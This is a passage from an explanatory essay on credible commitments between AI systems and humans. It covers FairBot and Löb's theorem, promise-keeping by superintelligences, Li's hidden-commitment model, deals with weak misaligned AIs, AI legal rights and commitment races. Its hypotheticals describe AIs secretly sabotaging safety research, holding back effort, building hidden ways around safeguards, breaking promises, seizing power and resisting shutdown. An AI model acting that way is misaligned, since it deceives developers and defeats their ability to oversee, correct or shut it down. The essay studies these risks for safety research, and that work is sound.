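It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. The argument then runs as follows:

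1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.
2. The second FairBot's code makes it cooperate if A is provable. Anyone reading the code can therefore prove "if A is provable, then B is true". Reading the first FairBot's code gives "if B is provable, then A is true".
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, and by step 2 both are true. The system can therefore prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
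4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The same reasoning does not produce mutual defection, because a FairBot cooperates when it proves that its opponent will cooperate but has no matching rule for defecting when it proves the opposite.

Two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. If ordinary arithmetic is sound, no program can exploit them, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate. A real program could not search for proofs forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that checks only those up to a certain length still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough.

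FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which must also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. It resembles the self-interested updateless party, which has no reason to share with someone who would have shared regardless.

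*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes further variants. One looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will too. Another simulates its opponent instead of using proofs, but with a small probability ε it skips the simulation and cooperates immediately, so the chain of simulations ends after about 1/ε steps on average.

### FairBot in the draw

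The two parties to the draw could each submit a program that follows this rule: "If I draw 100 units, share them if I can prove that the other program would have shared with me if it had drawn them." Löb's theorem applies as before, with A now meaning that the first program shares if strong. Both programs share, and each party expects 7.906. A party whose program kept everything would expect only 7.5, because the other program would find no proof that it shares.

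Neither party needs to be able to punish the other after the draw, but the program that acts must be the one the other party read. If the strong party can replace its program after drawing 100 units, a proof that the original program would share doesn't show that the replacement will. A useful proof would have to show both that the program would share and that it would never turn itself into one that wouldn't.

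This is much harder if the strong party will also become far more intelligent. The weak party would then have to reason about a system that doesn't exist yet and that it may be unable to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares use mathematical proofs as a stand-in for other kinds of reasoning, and they don't expect real AIs to rely on them. They also object to proposals to run an AI through a theorem prover, since nobody knows of a provable theorem about an AI in an unfamiliar environment that would guarantee good results for everyone.

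Two superintelligences might be able to understand each other well enough to rely on an agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could also build a third one together and gradually give it enough power to carry out their agreement. Humans could not take part on equal terms because they cannot understand an AI's mind as well as another superintelligence might.

### Would a superintelligence keep its promises to humans?

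Suppose people can still shut down an AI that does not care about them. The AI promises that if they let it become a superintelligence, it will use a substantial fraction of the universe's resources to build a future they would like. In their essay on AI promises, Yudkowsky and Soares advise people to refuse this offer. They expect that the AI will not value keeping its word, and that nobody will be able to punish it for breaking its promise once it is a superintelligence.

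Some people regard the human sense of honour as an accident of evolution that AI training is unlikely to reproduce. Even if developers trained an AI to keep deals, it might learn something only loosely related to what they intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream while selecting for reproduction. An AI that protects its goals would then protect this distorted version.

Their second argument would apply even to an AI that could bind itself. They imagine a company whose rival is two months away from building an AI that would kill everyone and destroy the company's AI. The company and its AI would both gain from a deal. But if the AI says it has made a binding commitment, people can't tell whether this is true, a lie, or a mistake about what it will want later. They would not know whether any tools it gave them for reading its mind worked, and an AI clever enough to help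 them build safeguards could leave itself a way around them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. A salesman asks $8,000 for a car that he says works, so the buyer should pay only if the chance that it works is above 80%. But the salesman can see whether the buyer knows anything about cars, and if the buyer doesn't, he brings out a broken one.

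Suppose the salesman charges $8,000 for a car, and a working one costs him $6,000 while a broken one costs him nothing. He makes $2,000 on a working car and $8,000 on a broken one, so he will offer a working car only if the buyer is more than four times as likely to accept it as to accept a broken one. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will get a broken car, however badly he needs one that works. In the same way, an AI might keep its promises to those who can tell whether an AI will keep its word, and cheat everyone else.

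This is a good reason to refuse the offer, but it does not show that every superintelligence would break its promise. That claim depends on the first argument, about what AIs will value, which is harder to test. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, particularly if their developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They expect this behaviour to stop once the AI becomes much more capable. They think of the later AI as a different person, and point out that most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four.

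This seems to conflict with Everitt and colleagues' result that a well-designed agent keeps its goals when it modifies itself, but the agents in their model start with an exact utility function. A real AI might start with a mixture of conflicting tendencies and work out what it values only as it becomes more capable. If so, the AI could lose its commitment to a sincere promise without ever deciding to abandon a goal. Tests of whether current models keep their word in small games cannot show which description will fit a superintelligence.

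### Commitment power that nobody can see

*Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about parties that really can be trusted. In the main example, a company offers an interest rate to an investor, who decides how much to lend. The company then either repays the loan with interest or defaults, in which case a court gives its assets to the investor. A company with more assets has more to lose by defaulting, so it has more commitment power.

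Suppose one company has assets of 0.39 and another has 0.75. If investors know these figures, each company offers the highest rate they can trust it to pay, up to 50%. The weaker company offers 30%, borrows 0.3 and makes a profit of 0.21. The stronger one offers 50%, borrows 0.5 and makes 0.25.

If only the companies know what they own, the weaker one could also offer 50%, borrow 0.5 and default. It would gain 1 from its project and lose its 0.39 of assets, for a profit of 0.61. Investors expect this, so they no longer trust the offer. In Li's equilibrium, both companies offer 30% and each earn 0.21, so the stronger one gains nothing from being more reliable.

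In principle, investors could lend to both companies at a higher rate, knowing that the weaker one would default. But they would lend less for fear of default. The stronger company could then offer to pay a slightly lower rate, which would appeal only to a company that meant to repay. Investors who understood this would trust the new offer, so lending to both companies at the higher rate would not last.

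That step relies on an assumption called the Intuitive Criterion. When a company makes an unexpected offer, investors rule out any type of company that would lose by making it, no matter what investors believed about the company. In the model, the parties also deal only once, and investors learn about the company only from its offer. In some earlier models of repeated relationships, private information about commitment does change the contract. Li suggests that the difference comes from the repetition, or from how those papers chose among equilibria.

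If the result carries over to AIs, people would offer a trustworthy AI only the terms they would offer the least trustworthy AI they could not rule out. Under Li's formula for known assets, a company with almost nothing to lose can borrow almost nothing. So if people cannot rule out that an AI would break any promise, they may have no deal to offer it.

What an inspection has to achieve depends on how the terms are set. In the draw, where the terms are fixed at equal shares, an honest party can sign if the other is more than 72% likely to share, so any evidence that raises this chance is useful. In Li's model, where the party that may break its word proposes the terms, evidence helps only if it rules out the worst case. Companies with the same credit rating, for example, all get the terms suited to the least reliable among them. An audit that sorted AIs into grades would have the same effect.

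Li's investors know the possible types of company and what each would do. People know much less about future AIs, so the comparison is inexact and the worst case is harder to rule out.

### Deals with AIs that are still weak

Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris propose making deals with an AI before it is strong enough to have a good alternative. They have in mind an AI that secretly has its own goals and sabotages its developers' work, but has at most about a 1% chance of ever gaining significant control over the future. A more capable model will soon replace it.

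Under the deal, the AI would show its developers how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging their safety research and tell them about security flaws. In return, the company would donate to a foundation set up to serve the AI's interests. Much of the AI's help would be useful immediately, so people would not have to rely on what it might do as a superintelligence.

The table roughly shows why the timing matters. It gives the smallest share of all future resources that an AI would accept instead of trying to seize everything. It assumes that accepting the deal means giving up the attempt, and that the AI gets nothing if the attempt fails or people break their promise.

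| Chance of seizing everything | Chance that people pay | Share needed if utility is r | Share needed if utility is √r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 4% |
| 40% | 50% | 80% | 64% |

A weak AI that wants more of everything without limit may still accept a fairly small share, but the share it requires grows quickly as it becomes stronger or trusts people less. Redwood Research guesses that an AI's chances of taking over improve drastically once it can do all the work of AI research, so the time for such deals may be short.

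The AI could still cheat without anyone noticing, for example by holding back its best ideas. Redwood Research therefore suggests keeping records and delaying most of the payment until people have better tools for examining what the AI did and why. The delay gives the AI a reason to want people to stay in control, because otherwise nobody will pay it. However, it might hope for a better reward from a later AI that takes over. The essay compares the AI to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying the city to the attackers, and notes that such traitors have had mixed results in the past.

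Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* argues for deals on the grounds that, without them, an AI that could try to seize power but might fail would have no cooperative alternative.

### Legal rights for AIs

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose using the law to give AIs a lasting reason to cooperate. As *Beyond control the strategic case for AI rights* summarises their argument, an AI that expects people to shut it down has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act first. Each side may then attack because it fears the other will. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because a fine won't deter an AI that already expects to be deleted.

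Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be switched off would solve this. Any security it gave the AI would take some control away from people, so they would be tempted to withdraw the right, and the AI would know this. Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs rights to own property and make enforceable contracts. Both sides gain from trade, so each would lose something by attacking.

This agreement is self-enforcing, so it holds only while the AI expects to gain more from trading with people than from taking what they have. Property rights could help an AI accumulate enough resources to stop needing trade. They are therefore more useful for keeping peace with AIs of roughly human strength than for binding a superintelligence.

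### When the developer is the strong party

In a deal with a weak AI, the developer may break its word. Once the AI has revealed its goals and reported the security flaws, paying it costs the developer money and brings no further help from it. The AI can't sue, may not remember the deal, and could be out of use by the time payment is due.

The AI also has little way to check whether the offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* says that AIs are very poorly placed to judge what people tell them, because people have so much control over them. Developers sometimes train models on invented facts or tell them false things in tests, so an AI has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. Negotiating is also risky. If the AI admits to being misaligned and no deal follows, its developers still have that information.

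The foundation that Redwood Research proposes would help if the company gave it the money at the start, because the AI would then have to trust only the trustees. But the law isn't designed to make trustees serve an AI, so the choice of trustees would matter a great deal. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, which credits its central idea to the law professor Gabriel Weil, suggests that the company sign contracts with people who act on the AI's behalf. Courts already enforce contracts between people and companies, so the AI would not need a court to recognise its own claim, but it would have to trust these people to pass on the benefits.

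Neither arrangement helps if the AI thinks the foundation or the contract is fictional. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) is meant to let models trust a company's honest offers. Redwood Research suggests a marker in the prompt that only the company can produce and would never attach to a false statement. The AI would still have to learn about this policy from sources the company could influence, so outside confirmation would make the policy more convincing.

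The company could also pay quickly. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, which do not depend on people's long-term promises. This gives the company little opportunity to break its word, but people can then pay only for help whose value they can check soon.

Li's result may also apply to developers. If an AI cannot tell an honest company from a dishonest one, it may treat both as dishonest. A law that made every developer honour its deals could then achieve more than the goodwill of a single company.

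Developers and users are already building a record that may appear in later models' training data. In 2024, some people found that ChatGPT gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000, which they never intended to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this even though they think ChatGPT is probably not conscious. They predict that a superintelligence would break its promises, but they say this doesn't entitle people to break theirs first.

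### Commitment races

Others have more reason to trust an AI that can visibly bind itself, but the AI can also use this ability to get better terms. Suppose that, before the draw, one party makes itself unable to accept less than 68 of the 125 units, whichever of them turns out strong. The other party should accept the guaranteed 57 that remain, because refusing means facing the draw, which is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 56.25. But if both parties bind themselves to demand 68 before learning what the other has done, they cannot agree, and both lose the insurance.

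Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about consequences may rush to commit themselves like this. They will threaten agents they expect to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves, so whoever commits first has the advantage. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

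In a race to commit, an agent is behind if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, even if it commits first by the clock. An agent that predicts others well may have to respond to commitments they have not made yet, so it has a reason to bind itself before it thinks too hard about the other agents. Becoming updateless can be part of this race, since it amounts to making many commitments at once.

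Even agents that only want fair treatment can end up fighting. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with having no agreement. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, as Gauthier's rule does for two parties.

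Suppose one side has a 90% chance of winning the contest for 10,000 units. The Nash solution gives that side about 8,847 units and the trailing side 1,153. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 8,489 and 1,511. If each side has bound itself to accept no less than its share under the solution that favours it, their demands add up to 10,358 units. This exceeds the total by less than 4%, but the two sides cannot agree and return to the contest, which is worth only as much as a guaranteed 3,981 units to the favoured side and 2.5 to the trailing side.

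*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even intelligent agents who foresee the danger may not wait, because each can gain by committing first, although they would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing. People are partly protected because they are bad at binding themselves to threats. A toddler who threatens to hold her breath until her parents give her sweets can't carry out the threat, whereas an AI might make such a threat credible by changing its code. The essay says this risk deserves more attention but does not claim that disaster is likely.

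A mandatory delay between announcing a commitment and making it binding might reduce the danger. Agents would see what the others had announced before deciding whether to bind themselves, so the two sides in the contest could notice that their demands were incompatible while they could still change them. But agents might then race to commit to how they would behave during the delay.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that superintelligences could avoid the problem, but its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that when two commitments conflict only slightly, as in the contest, the parties could keep the conflict from becoming a disaster.

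The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, is working on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off however the bargaining turns out. For example, two sides could agree that if their demands conflict, they will hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction. The group warned in April 2026 that AIs, or the people directing them, might rule out such arrangements by making incompatible commitments first. It plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.
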